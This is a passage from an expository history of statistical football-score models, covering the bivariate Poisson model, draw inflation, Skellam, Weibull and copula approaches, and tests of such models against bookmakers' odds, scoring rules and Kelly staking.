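Karlis and Ntzoufras argued that such changes matter to a bettor even when the correlation between the two teams' goals looks negligible, and noted that it is usually below 0.05 in real data. Suppose that both teams have a scoring rate of 1 and a bookmaker offers fair odds calculated from the independent model. By their figures, a bet on the draw then earns 3.2% on average if the true λ3 is 0.05, and 6.6% if it is 0.1. In the running example the gain would be 4.4%. Real odds include a margin, though, and at the odds of 3.74 that go with a 7% margin, the same bet would lose about 3%.

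### The regression model

To use the distribution for a league, Karlis and Ntzoufras gave each team an attack and a defence strength, as Maher did, but attached them to λ1 and λ2:

$$\ln\lambda_1 = c + \ln\gamma + \ln\alpha_i + \ln\beta_j, \qquad \ln\lambda_2 = c + \ln\alpha_j + \ln\beta_i$$

The constant c sets the general level of scoring. In the simplest version, λ3 is the same for every match. It can also have its own regression equation, with effects for the home team, the away team or both, so that the dependence between the two scores varies with the teams playing.

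The parameters don't mean quite the same as in Maher's model, because the strengths multiply only part of the scoring rate, and λ3 is then added. If λ3 is 0.26, even the worst attack against the best defence has a scoring rate above 0.26. In the Italian data below, the home effect ln γ is 0.36 with independent goals and 0.47 in the bivariate model, but in both models the home team's full scoring rate is about 1.4 times the away team's when two average sides meet.

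### Estimating it with the EM algorithm

The likelihood is awkward to maximise because every match contributes a sum over the possible values of W3. If the values of W1, W2 and W3 were known for each match, the task would be three ordinary Poisson regressions. The EM (expectation–maximisation) algorithm exploits this by filling in the missing values and then refining them. In 2005 Karlis and Ntzoufras, in *Bivariate Poisson and Diagonal Inflated Bivariate Poisson Regression Models in R*, published free software that works as follows:

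1. Start with a guess for all the parameters.
2. For each match, calculate s, the expected value of W3 given the score and the current parameters (the E-step).
3. Treat x − s, y − s and s as if they were the observed values of W1, W2 and W3, and fit a Poisson regression to each (the M-step).
4. Return to step 2 with the new parameters, and stop when the log-likelihood no longer rises appreciably.

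The expected value in the second step has a short formula:

$$s = \lambda_3\,\frac{P(x-1,\, y-1)}{P(x, y)}$$

with s = 0 if either team failed to score. To derive it, weight each term in the probability of the score by its k. Since k/k! = 1/(k − 1)!, one factor of λ3 comes out, and the rest is the probability of a score with one goal fewer on each side.

With the example's λ1 = 1.5, λ2 = 1.0 and λ3 = 0.1, a 1–1 draw gives s = 0.1/1.6, or about 0.06. A 2–1 win gives 0.12, a 2–2 draw 0.22 and a 3–3 draw 0.46. The algorithm splits a 2–2 draw into 1.78 goals for each team alone and 0.22 shared. The regressions work with fractional goals. If all matches had the same parameters, the new λ3 would be the average of s over all matches.

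Each round of the EM algorithm raises the log-likelihood or leaves it unchanged, which makes the method more dependable than the Newton–Raphson searches that had run into convergence problems. But it can be slow, and Karlis and Ntzoufras needed 164 rounds for 100 simulated pairs of counts with no explanatory variables. They also fitted the model by Markov chain Monte Carlo, using the same split but drawing a random whole number for W3 where the EM algorithm calculates its average.

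### Serie A, 1991/92

Their main football example was the 306 matches of one Italian season, in which 111 matches, or 36%, were draws. They compared models by AIC, which is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood, so lower is better. These are the figures from the 2005 paper, which corrected some of the parameter counts:

| Model | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
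| Independent Poisson | 36 | −771.5 | 1615.0 |
| Bivariate Poisson, constant λ3 | 37 | −765.0 | 1603.9 |
| λ3 depends on the home team | 54 | −758.9 | 1625.8 |
| λ3 depends on the away team | 54 | −755.6 | 1619.2 |
| λ3 depends on both teams | 71 | −745.9 | 1633.7 |
| Constant λ3, extra 0–0 draws | 38 | −765.0 | 1605.9 |
| Constant λ3, extra 0–0 and 1–1 draws | 39 | −756.6 | 1591.1 |

Adding one parameter, a constant λ3, raised the log-likelihood by 6.5, far more than chance would usually produce. The estimate of λ3 was 0.26, which implies a correlation of about 0.27 between the goals of two average teams. This is well above the correlations in pooled data, which are below 0.05. Pooling strong and weak teams probably explains part of the difference.

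Letting λ3 vary by team was not worthwhile. The version with effects for both teams added 34 parameters and raised the maximum log-likelihood by 19, but 34 useless parameters would raise it by about 17 on average. The dependence may still vary in some other way. McHale and Scarf (2011) later developed the idea that it depends on how evenly matched the teams are, which requires far fewer parameters than a separate effect for each club.

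The improvement per match was 0.021, about 40 times what Foulds's test implied for ρ over 19 Premier League seasons. But this was one season with an exceptional number of draws, and Karlis and Ntzoufras measured the fit on the same matches they used to estimate the model. In their other example, 157 Champions League matches from 2000/01, λ3 added only 2.1 to the log-likelihood (p = 0.04), and the fitted model gave about 17 goalless draws when there had been 10.

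The Italian draws show the same weakness:

| Draws in Serie A, 1991/92 | 0–0 | 1–1 | 2–2 | 3–3 | 4–4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 38 | 58 | 10 | 4 | 1 | 111 |
| Independent Poisson | 38 | 33 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 81 |
| Bivariate Poisson, constant λ3 | 49 | 35 | 11 | 2 | 0 | 97 |
| Bivariate Poisson, extra 0–0 and 1–1 draws | 43 | 58 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 112 |

The independent model predicted 30 fewer draws than occurred, and most of the missing draws were 1–1. Adding the shared component raised the predicted number by 16, but 11 of these were 0–0 draws that did not happen and only two were 1–1. As in the running example, the component put the extra probability mainly on 0–0, so it improved the predicted total of draws more than the predictions for individual scores.

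### Adding draws directly

Karlis and Ntzoufras therefore added a second ingredient, diagonal inflation. With probability 1 − p the score comes from the bivariate Poisson distribution, and with probability p it is a draw whose number of goals comes from another distribution, D:

$$P(x, y) = \begin{cases}(1-p)\,BP(x, y) & x \neq y\\ (1-p)\,BP(x, x) + p\,D(x) & x = y\end{cases}$$

BP is the bivariate Poisson probability. D can be a Poisson or geometric distribution, or a list of probabilities for 0–0, 1–1 and so on up to some limit.

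In Serie A the best version allowed extra probability on 0–0 and 1–1. This extra probability, p, was estimated at 0.09, all of it on 1–1. The model still included the common component, with λ3 now at 0.23. Allowing extra probability on 0–0 alone did not improve the fit, and allowing it on 2–2 and 3–3 as well barely helped.

With λ3 = 0.1 and this amount of inflation, the probability of 1–1 in the running example would be 0.91 × 11.88% + 9%, or 19.8%, and the probability of a draw would be 32.6%. The inflation also changes the average number of goals, which the Dixon–Coles correction does not. The home team's average would fall from 1.60 to 1.55, because the inflation would set its score to exactly one goal in 9% of matches.

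Each team's total is now a mixture, so its variance no longer has to equal its mean. Extra 1–1 draws can make the goals underdispersed, while extra 0–0 draws make them overdispersed. Inflation also creates dependence of its own. With λ3 = 0 and all the inflation on 1–1, the general formula in the 2005 paper reduces to

$$\operatorname{Cov}(X, Y) = p(1-p)(\lambda-1)(\mu-1)$$

This is negative if one team's scoring rate is above 1 and the other's is below 1, so the inflated model is not restricted to positive correlation.

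The E-step must also compute the probability that a given draw came from the inflation component. For a 1–1 draw in the example, this is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.91 × 0.119), or 45%, so the match has a weight of only 55% in the regressions that estimate the teams' strengths. A 1–1 draw away to the champions therefore raises a weak team's rating less than it would in the plain model.

### The Skellam model of the goal difference

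In 2009 Karlis and Ntzoufras instead modelled only the margin, Z = X − Y. Z follows a Skellam distribution with parameters λ1 and λ2, which depend on attack, defence and home advantage as before. They estimated the model by Bayesian methods.

W3 cancels whatever its distribution, so there is no λ3 to estimate. The shared part need not be Poisson and could differ from match to match, and each team's total need not be Poisson either. The model still assumes that W1 and W2 are independent Poisson variables, but this is weaker than assuming it of the goals themselves. Draws are also simple to inflate because they all have Z = 0. A zero-inflated version adds probability at that one value, so the modeller doesn't have to choose which drawn scores to inflate.

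A Skellam distribution describes only the goal difference, Z. That is enough to simulate a league table with points and goal difference, but not to forecast exact scores, total goals or whether both teams will score. For example, if λ1 = 1.5 and λ2 = 1.0, Z has the same distribution whether λ3, the common component, is 0 or 0.5. But the match averages 2.5 goals in the first case and 3.5 in the second, and the chance of two goals or fewer falls from 54% to 35%.

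Using only the margin also discards information about the teams. A team with a strong attack and a weak defence differs from an average team mainly in how widely its margins vary, and variances are hard to estimate. Over 38 matches like the running example, estimating λ1 + λ2 from the margins alone gives a standard error of about 0.6 goals, compared with about 0.3 for the total scoring rate estimated from goal counts.

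Shahtahmassebi and Moyeed (2016) extended the approach in *An application of the generalized Poisson difference distribution to the Bayesian modelling* by replacing the Skellam distribution with a more general one. Smit, Ravazzolo and Rossini (2020) extended it in *Dynamic Bayesian forecasting of English Premier League match results* by letting the scoring abilities change over time.

### Does inflation explain anything?

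A critic could object that diagonal inflation corrects the number of draws without explaining it, since the parameter p doesn't correspond to anything in how teams play. The inflated model's fitted number of 1–1 draws matches the actual 58, but this isn't evidence for the model, because p was free to take whatever value closed the gap. The value of p also doesn't depend on which teams are playing. In the 1991/92 estimates, Milan were the strongest side and Ascoli one of the weakest, and Milan's mean score at home to Ascoli was about 4.5 goals. The bivariate part of the model gave a 1–1 draw in that match a probability of about 0.5%. Inflation raises this to 9.5%, making 1–1 the fourth most likely score.

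One reply is that a forecaster needs the right probabilities more than a reason for them. The excess was also real, since 58 is about four standard errors above the 35 that the plain bivariate model predicted. The Dixon–Coles factor τ has no footballing derivation either, and Karlis and Ntzoufras treat that model as another case of inflation, spread over four cells. They also use Australian health data to show that p can have its own regression equation. In football, p could shrink as the gap between the teams grows, which would deal with the Milan problem.

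They attribute the excess to the popularity of 1–1 in Italian football at the time. This describes the excess more than it explains it, and the obvious causes fit poorly. If teams were settling for a point, there should have been extra goalless draws too, but the independent model already predicted the right number. Trailing teams attacking harder would not change the number of goalless draws, but in the earlier illustration a 20% increase in their scoring rate raised the share of 1–1 draws by only about 1.2 percentage points, while the excess in Serie A was about 8.

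Without a cause, nobody can know in advance whether the next season or another league will have the same excess. Macrì-Demartino and colleagues included all these models in their tests on the second half of 2024/25. With their own method for changing team strengths, the Brier scores were:

| League | Independent | Bivariate | Bivariate, inflated | Skellam | Skellam, zero-inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
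| Bundesliga | 0.677 | 0.661 | 0.694 | 0.664 | 0.664 |
| Premier League | 0.584 | 0.579 | 0.594 | 0.601 | 0.604 |
| La Liga | 0.585 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.583 |

The plain bivariate model did slightly better than the independent one in each league. Inflating the probability of draws made the forecasts worse in Germany and England and no better in Spain. In the Bundesliga, the inflated model scored worse than a forecast that gives each result a probability of one third, which scores 0.667. Half a season has only 153 matches in Germany and 190 in England and Spain, so the smaller differences may be noise. Over the last three rounds, inflation helped a little in England and Spain but worsened the Bundesliga score from 0.678 to 0.735. These results are a reason to check, before using inflation, that the league still has more draws than the plain model predicts in matches it has not seen.

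## 2004 to 2021: testing the models against bookmakers

Bookmakers' odds are harder to beat than the forecasts of rival models. Bookmakers have seen the same results as the modeller, usually know who is injured, and lose money when they are wrong. A model that forecasts better than Maher's or Dixon and Coles's may still add no information beyond what is in the odds.

For economists, whether models can beat bookmakers is a question of market efficiency. Whelan (2026), in *Efficiencies and Favourite-Longshot Bias*, calls a betting market weakly efficient if no easy strategy makes money from the bookmakers, and strongly efficient if every bet has the same expected return. Strong efficiency is much harder to achieve. If bets on outsiders lose 20% on average and bets on favourites lose 5%, the market is not strongly efficient, even though bettors lose money on both. Whelan's model of a monopoly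 bookmaker predicts this pattern, known as the favourite–longshot bias, in a market that is still weakly efficient.

### The hurdle and the stake

A bet's expected profit, pD − 1, is positive only if the true probability p is high enough to cover the overround. If the bookmaker's own estimate is b, and an overround of V falls evenly on all the outcomes, the odds D are 1/(b(1 + V)) and the bet breaks even at

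$$p = b\,(1 + V)$$

Suppose the bookmaker in the running example agrees with the independent model that the home win has a probability of 48.96%. *Efficiency in Betting Markets* (Deschamps and Gergaud, 2007) found an average overround of 12.3% in English football in 2002/03. With a 12% overround, a bet on the home win would break even if the true probability were 54.8%, about six percentage points above the bookmaker's estimate. By 2016–18 the overround on Premier League results was about 4%, according to *Betting markets for English Premier League results and scorelines* (Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams, 2020). The same bet would then break even at 50.9%, about two points above the estimate.

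The bettor must also decide how much to stake. The Kelly criterion chooses the fraction f of the bankroll that maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll after the bet:

$$p\ln\big(1 + f(D-1)\big) + (1-p)\ln(1-f)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$f = \frac{pD - 1}{D - 1}$$

which is the expected profit per unit divided by the profit if the bet wins. If the expected profit is negative, the rule is not to bet. The logarithm makes the bettor cautious, because losing half the bankroll hurts as much as doubling it helps, and it maximises the long-run growth rate when the probabilities are right. Boshnakov and colleagues used a Kelly-type strategy to test their Weibull model.

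For the earlier bet on the home win at odds of 1.90, where a model's 55% gave an expected profit of 4.5%, the Kelly stake is 0.045/0.90, or 5% of the bankroll. The table gives the outcome of 100 such bets, each of 5% of the current bankroll, for different true probabilities:

| True probability | Expected profit per unit staked | Typical bankroll after 100 bets, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (the model is right) | +4.5% | 1.12 |
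| 53% | +0.7% | 0.93 |
| 51% | −3.1% | 0.76 |
| 49% (the bookmaker is right) | −7.0% | 0.63 |

If the model's probability is four percentage points too high, the bets lose money on average. If the true probability is 53%, the bets are still good value, but the bankroll usually shrinks because the bettor is staking 5% of it when the right stake is 0.8%. Many bettors therefore stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount. If the model is right, staking half the Kelly amount gives about three-quarters of the growth.

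### Why the best-looking bets disappoint

Errors of this size don't cancel out, because betting on gaps between the model and the odds picks out the model's own mistakes.

Suppose the model's probabilities have errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the bookmaker's have errors of 3 points, and the two are independent. Of any gap between them, the bookmaker's error then accounts on average for

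$$\frac{3^2}{3^2 + 5^2} = 26\%$$

and the model's own error accounts for the rest. When the model's figure is 55% and the bookmaker's is 49%, the true probability averages about 50.6%. At odds of 1.90, a bet that seemed to offer a 4.5% profit loses 3.9%. The model would have to put the home win at about 63% before the bet broke even.

A high threshold, like the one in Dixon and Coles's 1997 betting test, helps in this example because a quarter of a large gap between the model's probability and the bookmaker's can exceed the overround. But it leaves few bets, and it works only if the errors follow the same pattern for large gaps as for smaller ones, which late injuries can prevent. It is usually safer to move the model's probability towards the bookmaker's, by an amount estimated from earlier matches, before looking for bets.

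### English odds, 1993 to 2006

Dixon and Pope studied the same period as Dixon and Coles, using a sample that Deschamps and Gergaud give as 6,629 matches from 1993/94 to 1995/96. They compared several bookmakers' odds on results and exact scores with a model's forecasts. They also looked for arbitrage, a guaranteed profit from betting on every outcome at different firms. They concluded that the market was inefficient. Bets on favourites returned less than bets on outsiders, the reverse of the usual bias. This is evidence against strong efficiency, but it doesn't by itself give bettors a way to profit. Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher (2020), in *Short and long-term biases in European football pre-game betting markets*, list no profitable strategy for this study in their survey of the literature.

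Other studies of the same decade disagreed about the direction of the bias. Deschamps and Gergaud report that Cain, Law and Peel found the ordinary favourite–longshot bias in 2,855 matches from 1991/92, while Kuypers found no bias in 3,382 matches from 1993 to 1995. Dixon and Pope found a reverse bias over a period that included those two seasons. Bookmakers may have changed how they set odds, but chance could also produce much of this variation, because returns on outsiders depend on a few wins at long odds. After 500 bets at odds of 8, the standard error of the average return is about 11 percentage points.

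An ordered probit model forecasts match results without modelling the score. It gives each match one number for the balance between the teams, adds random noise, and forecasts a home win if the total is above an upper threshold, an away win if it is below a lower one, and a draw in between. *Regression Models for Forecasting Goals and Match Results in Association Football* (Goddard, 2005) fitted this model and a bivariate Poisson model to the same 25 years of English league matches. A hybrid that used the teams' past goals to predict results directly forecast best, but the differences were small. For 1X2 bets, goals are therefore useful mainly as information about the teams. The score matrix is useful for betting on totals, handicaps or exact scores with one consistent set of probabilities.

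Result models can also use information that Dixon and Coles left out. Asimakopoulos and Goddard (2004), in *Forecasting football results and the efficiency of fixed-odds betting*, improved an ordered probit model by adding the importance of the match for promotion or relegation, each club's involvement in cups, and the distance between the two towns. According to Winkelmann and colleagues, the paper found profitable bets early and late in the season. A match late in the season may decide one team's year but not matter to the other, and a rating based on past scores can't show this.

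Forrest, Goddard and Simmons (2005), in *Odds-setters as forecasters*, compared a detailed model of this type with bookmakers' odds over five seasons, 1998/99 to 2002/03. The match counts in Kendall's summary of the paper add up to 9,727. The model forecast better than the bookmakers in the early seasons, but the bookmakers were ahead by the end. Forrest and colleagues link the change to growing competition, which made careless odds more expensive. Adding the odds to the model also improved its forecasts, so the bookmakers had information that the model's long list of variables missed.

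The betting results look better for the model. According to Kendall, indiscriminate bets lost about 12%, close to the overround, while backing the outcome with the highest expected return in each match lost only 0.2%. With nearly 10,000 bets at odds of around 3.5, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the model's advantage over random betting is well beyond chance, but it is unclear whether the model would have made a small profit or a small loss. These results are compatible with the bookmakers' better forecasts. A model can be less accurate overall and still be right often enough where it disagrees with the odds to recover the overround, as this one roughly did.

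Deschamps and Gergaud's data cover 8,377 matches from 2002/03 to 2005/06, with odds from six bookmakers. Bets on the fifth of away teams with the longest odds lost 23%, compared with 11% to 14% for the other away teams. Draws showed the opposite pattern, with bets at the longest odds losing 5% and those at the shortest losing 12%. They found almost no relation between the odds on a draw and how often draws occurred. If the odds on draws vary but the true probability hardly does, the longest odds are automatically the best value. Bets on draws lost 7% overall, against 11% for home wins and 14% for away wins. This gap appeared only after 2002/03, when draws became slightly more frequent and the odds barely moved.

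### Betting on exact scores

Comparing a model with exact-score odds is the most direct test of its score matrix. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams studied all 760 Premier League matches of 2016/17 and 2017/18, using odds from just before kick-off. Their bivariate Poisson model included attack and defence strengths, recent form, league position, cup commitments and Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with defeats. They refitted it before each round on the previous year's matches.

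They tested each set of probabilities with a regression:

$$y = \alpha + \beta p + \varepsilon$$

Here y is 1 if the score occurred and 0 if it did not, and p is the forecast probability. An unbiased forecast has α = 0 and β = 1. For bookmakers' exact-score odds, after simple normalisation, β was 1.16. Rare scores such as 4–4 occurred less often than the odds implied and common ones more often, which is a favourite–longshot bias. The model had the opposite bias, with probabilities that were too low for high scores. For match results, the test did not detect bias in either the odds or the model.

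An encompassing test then checked whether either set of probabilities could predict the other's errors. The model's probabilities helped to predict the bookmakers' errors (t-statistic 8.8), but the bookmakers' probabilities did little to predict the model's errors (1.8, below the threshold of 3.8 that the authors set for such a large sample). They concluded that the model forecast exact scores better. *Evaluating Strange Forecasts* (Reade, Singleton and Brown, 2020) reached the same conclusion. It also found that probability forecasts contained more information than single predicted scores, though combining the two would probably work best.

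Simple normalisation may explain part of the model's advantage over the bookmakers. The overround on exact scores was about 12%, three times the overround on results. If most of it falls on unlikely scores, the normalised probabilities of those scores are too high. Part of the model's advantage would then come from correcting the conversion from odds to probabilities, not from judging the match better than the bookmakers did.

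In any case, the model's advantage did not make exact-score betting profitable. Reade, Singleton and Vaughan Williams bet the same amount on every match, choosing the most likely score within the most likely result. At average odds, these bets lost less than 12% in the first season and more than 25% in the second. Bets on the most likely result, at the best available odds, made 12.7% in the first season and lost 0.2% in the second. But backing the home team in every match at the best odds made 9.8% over the two seasons, more than the model's picks averaged. The researchers did not bet only when the expected return was positive, so this was a weak test of how much money the model could make. Still, always backing the home team requires no model, so its profit is a reason to be cautious about profits from only two seasons.

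### Five leagues over 14 seasons

Winkelmann, Ötting and Deutscher used a longer record to examine rules of this kind. They collected 25,564 matches from the top divisions of England, France, Germany, Italy and Spain, from 2005/06 to 2018/19, and averaged the odds of about 42 bookmakers per match. A logistic regression tested whether home advantage, promotion or the size of a club's crowd predicted winning bets beyond what the odds already implied. They then calculated the return from following each rule with equal stakes, in percent:

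| Bet on | England | France | Germany | Italy | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every home team | −1.7 | −6.1 | −4.7 | −6.3 | −3.2 |
| Home team against a promoted visitor | +4.4 | −7.1 | −9.8 | −4.4 | −2.0 |
| Away team at a promoted club | −9.1 | −9.3 | +0.5 | −1.3 | −5.0 |
| Promoted team at home | −3.6 | −11.4 | −13.5 | −11.8 | −11.8 |
| Promoted team away | −21.7 | −16.7 | +6.3 | −20.4 | −2.1 |
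| Team with far larger crowds | +2.6 | −1.6 | +0.5 | +4.0 | −2.8 |

Only six of the 30 combinations made a profit, and none of the rules worked in every league. Betting against promoted teams playing away in England looks the most dependable, with a profit in ten of the 14 seasons. But with 714 matches at typical odds of about 1.8, the standard error of its return is more than 3 percentage points, so the true return could plausibly be zero. Backing promoted teams away from home made 6.3% in Germany but lost 21.7% in England, and a bettor in 2005 would have had no obvious reason to choose Germany.

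The regression also showed home bias in England over the full period, but most of it came from a few seasons up to 2010/11. The average overround fell from more than 10% to about 5%, while the bookmakers' Brier scores improved only slightly, so the main change in these years was lower prices for bettors, more than better forecasts.

Winkelmann and his colleagues first emphasised that some strategies had remained profitable throughout. They were more sceptical in their revised version, *Betting Market Inefficiencies in European Football*, where they simulated an efficient market and counted how often a season would appear inefficient by chance. The real data contained barely more such seasons than the simulation. In *Are Betting Markets Inefficient?*, Winkelmann, Ötting and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to show how badly small samples can mislead. A literature made up mostly of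 studies of one to five seasons would report many biases even if none lasted.

### Which odds the model has to beat

The odds for a bet can mean the opening odds, which are the first a bookmaker publishes, or the closing odds. They can also mean the average across bookmakers at a given moment, or the best price, which is the highest that any bookmaker offers at that moment.

Choosing the best price can change a betting result more than changing the model. In Deschamps and Gergaud's study, betting indiscriminately lost about 11% across all six firms and 6.8% at the best of the six prices. Betting only on draws at the best price lost 4%. The gap is larger for always backing the home team in England. This made a profit of 5.4% in 2016/17 and 1.0% in 2017/18 at the average odds in Winkelmann and colleagues' data, but 9.8% over the same two seasons at the best odds in Reade, Singleton and Vaughan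 Williams's data. The odds in the two data sets may also have been recorded at different times, but a gap of more than six points is larger than most of the edges that modellers claim.

Testing a model against the best price is reasonable for a bettor who has accounts with all the firms and can place the full stake. But the best price is a poor measure of bookmakers' collective opinion, because it comes from whichever firm is most generous, sometimes by mistake. The average price, with the overround removed, is a better benchmark for forecasts.

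The result also depends on when the odds are taken. A model based on past scores uses the same information on Monday as on Saturday, while closing odds also reflect the line-ups and other bettors' money. A model can therefore lose to closing odds even if it uses past results well, and one that beats opening odds may not make money later in the week. A fair betting test uses odds available when the forecast was made, while a strict test of forecasting ability uses closing odds.

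*Investigating the efficiency of the Asian handicap football betting market* compares average and best odds over 13 Premier League seasons, for 1X2 bets and for Asian handicaps, which give the weaker team a head start in goals. When Arsenal played Crystal Palace in April 2019, the average 1X2 odds were 1.54, 4.44 and 6.03, an overround of 4.0%. With Arsenal starting one goal behind, the average handicap odds were 1.87 and 1.99, an overround of 3.7%, and a one-goal Arsenal win would have returned the stake. The study found that the handicap market had the same inefficiencies as the 1X2 market, despite its lower overround.

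### RPS or log loss?

Profit is a noisy way to judge a forecast, and it uses only the matches on which the model places a bet. Scoring rules use every match, but researchers disagree about which one to trust. Suppose the home team wins, after two forecasters gave these probabilities:

| | Home win | Draw | Away win | Log loss | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast A | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | **0.693** | 0.170 |
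| Forecast B | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.734 | **0.138** |

A scores better on log loss because it gave more probability to the home win, while B scores better on the RPS because it gave far less to the away win. Constantinou and Fenton would prefer B because they want a score to take the order of the results into account.

Wheatcroft accepts that the three results have an order, but argues that a scoring rule should not reward a forecast for giving more probability to results close to the actual one. Only one of the three happens, and a bet that nearly wins pays nothing. He also tested the rules in simulations, where he knew the true probabilities and could check how well each rule identified the better of two forecasts. Log loss did so more reliably than the RPS or the Brier score. This matters because football offers few matches, and an inefficient scoring rule needs more of them to identify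 the better forecast.

The Kelly criterion provides another reason to use log loss. At fair odds, a Kelly bettor divides the whole bankroll among the three results in proportion to the bettor's own probabilities. If the bettor gave the actual result a probability of p and the bookmaker gave it b, the match multiplies the bankroll by p/b. The logarithm of that factor is the bookmaker's log loss minus the bettor's, so the bankroll grows in the long run exactly when the bettor has the lower log loss. With a 5% overround, a bettor who covered every result in every match would need a log loss 0.049 (ln 1.05) lower than the bookmaker's to break even. That is almost half the improvement Liang's statistical model made over giving each result a probability of one third. Bettors who can skip matches have an easier task.

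A defender of the RPS can answer that both rules are proper. That settles nothing when both forecasts are wrong, which in football they always are. Let the truth be the running example's 48.96%, 24.89% and 26.15%. Forecaster C moves ten percentage points from the draw to the home win, and forecaster D moves eight points from the home win to the away win. Over many such matches they would average:

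| | Log loss | Brier score | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 1.047 | 0.630 | 0.2215 |
| C, too few draws | 1.083 | 0.650 | **0.2265** |
| D, too many away wins | **1.064** | **0.643** | 0.2279 |

More matches would only make this disagreement clearer. Its source becomes visible once the running totals in the RPS are written out. The second total falls short of 1 by the probability of an away win, which gives

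$$\text{RPS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p_H - o_H)^2 + (p_A - o_A)^2\right]$$

The RPS has no separate term for the draw. An error on the draw counts only through the errors it causes in the home and away probabilities, so C is penalised for one error and D for two. This matters when comparing these models because the Dixon–Coles correction, the shared component of the bivariate Poisson and diagonal inflation all exist mainly to get draws right, and the RPS, which Koopman and Lit, and Ridall and colleagues, used to compare models, gives draws the least weight. Log loss can be heavily affected by a single match, since one result to which a model gave 1% adds as much as six ordinary home wins in the running example. If a ranking of models changes with the scoring rule, the safest conclusion is that the matches don't yet show which model forecasts better.

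## 2007 to 2017: copulas and Weibull counts

Most of the models so far assume that each team's goals follow a Poisson distribution, and differ in how they estimate the scoring rates or link the two totals. Statisticians in Salford and Manchester replaced the Poisson distribution with one based on a different pattern of waiting times between goals, and linked the two teams' goals with a copula, a general way of joining two distributions.

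### Waiting times between goals

Poisson counts imply exponential waiting times between goals, so the chance of a goal never changes. A team with a scoring rate of 1.6 goals per match has a 1.8% chance of scoring in the next minute, whether its last goal came two minutes or an hour ago. Statisticians call this chance, per unit of time, the hazard.

The Weibull distribution lets the hazard change with the time since the last goal. The probability that a goal arrives within time t, measured in matches, is 1 − e^(−rtᶜ), and the hazard is

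$$h(t) = r\,c\,t^{\,c-1}$$

where r is a rate parameter and c is the shape. If c = 1, the hazard is constant and the waiting times are exponential. It rises with time if c is above 1 and falls if c is below 1.

To turn waiting times into goal counts, suppose a team scores x + 1 goals by time t. Its first goal came at some time u, and exactly x more followed in the time that was left. Adding up over every possible u gives

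$$P_{x+1}(t) = \int_0^t P_x(t-u)\,f(u)\,du$$

where f is the density of the waiting time. This integral has no simple solution for the Weibull distribution, and an earlier model used gamma waiting times instead. Adrian, Bradlow and colleagues (2013), in *Count Models Based on Weibull Interarrival Times*, solved the problem by writing the exponential as a power series and integrating it term by term. For a whole match (t = 1), the result is

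$$P(X = x) = \sum_{j=x}^{\infty}\frac{(-1)^{x+j}\,r^{j}\,a_j^{(x)}}{\Gamma(cj+1)}$$

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers, so that Γ(n + 1) = n!. The coefficients come from a recursion:

$$a_j^{(0)} = \frac{\Gamma(cj+1)}{j!}, \qquad a_j^{(x+1)} = \sum_{m=x}^{j-1} a_m^{(x)}\,\frac{\Gamma(cj-cm+1)}{(j-m)!}$$

When c = 1, every Γ(cj + 1) becomes j!, and the coefficients become the binomial numbers j!/(x!(j − x)!). The sum is then

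$$\frac{r^x}{x!}\sum_{j=x}^{\infty}\frac{(-r)^{j-x}}{(j-x)!} = \frac{e^{-r}r^x}{x!}$$

which is the Poisson distribution again. The formula looks worse than it is to use. Fifty terms are enough for football scores, and Adrian and his colleagues did their calculations in Excel.

A rising hazard spaces the goals more evenly, so the totals vary less from match to match. Adrian and colleagues found by simulation that the counts are underdispersed when c is above 1 and overdispersed when it is below 1. With a mean of 2, the variance is 0.88 if c = 1.5 and 3.40 if c = 0.5, compared with 2 for the Poisson distribution.

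Football needs much smaller departures. The table keeps the expected goals of the running example, 1.6 and 1.1, and uses shapes of 1.05 for the home team and 0.983 for the away team, which are close to later estimates for the Premier League. Probabilities are in percent:

| Goals | Home, Poisson | Home, c = 1.05 | Away, Poisson | Away, c = 0.983 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.2 | 19.2 | 33.3 | 33.6 |
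| 1 | 32.3 | 33.0 | 36.6 | 36.3 |
| 2 | 25.8 | 26.6 | 20.1 | 20.0 |
| 3 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 4+ | 7.9 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 |

No probability moves by more than about a percentage point. If the two teams' goals are independent, the chance of a draw stays at 24.9%, and that of "under 2.5 goals" goes from 49.4% to 49.2%. (The parameter r is not itself the scoring rate unless c = 1. The home team needs r = 1.65 to average 1.6 goals.)

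### Joining two distributions with a copula

A copula joins two distributions without altering either. It works with cumulative probabilities. Let u be the probability that the home team scores at most x goals, and v the probability that the away team scores at most y. The copula C(u, v) gives the probability that both happen. If the teams' goals are independent, C(u, v) is simply uv. The Frank copula is

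$$C(u, v) = -\frac{1}{\kappa}\ln\left(1 + \frac{(e^{-\kappa u}-1)(e^{-\kappa v}-1)}{e^{-\kappa}-1}\right)$$

A positive κ makes high scores for one team tend to occur with high scores for the other, while a negative κ makes them tend to occur with low scores. The two scores become independent as κ approaches 0. The bivariate Poisson model allows only positive dependence.

The probability of one exact score comes from differences. Write F and G for the two cumulative distributions. Then

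$$P(x, y) = C(F(x), G(y)) - C(F(x-1), G(y)) - C(F(x), G(y-1)) + C(F(x-1), G(y-1))$$

The probability of a 1–1 draw is the probability that neither team scores more than once, minus the part where the home team fails to score and the part where the away team fails to score, plus the probability of 0–0, which has been subtracted twice. In the running example with κ = −0.456, that is 0.3550 − 0.1333 − 0.1621 + 0.0592 = 0.1188.

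The table compares this copula, still with Poisson goals, with the Dixon–Coles correction, in percent:

| | Independent | Frank copula, κ = −0.456 | Dixon–Coles, ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0 | 6.72 | 5.92 | 7.90 |
| 1–0 | 10.75 | 10.29 | 9.57 |
| 0–1 | 7.39 | 7.41 | 6.21 |
| 1–1 | 11.83 | 11.88 | 13.01 |
| 2–0 | 8.60 | 8.99 | 8.60 |
| 0–2 | 4.07 | 4.51 | 4.07 |
| 2–2 | 5.20 | 4.98 | 5.20 |
| Any draw | 24.89 | 23.76 | 27.26 |

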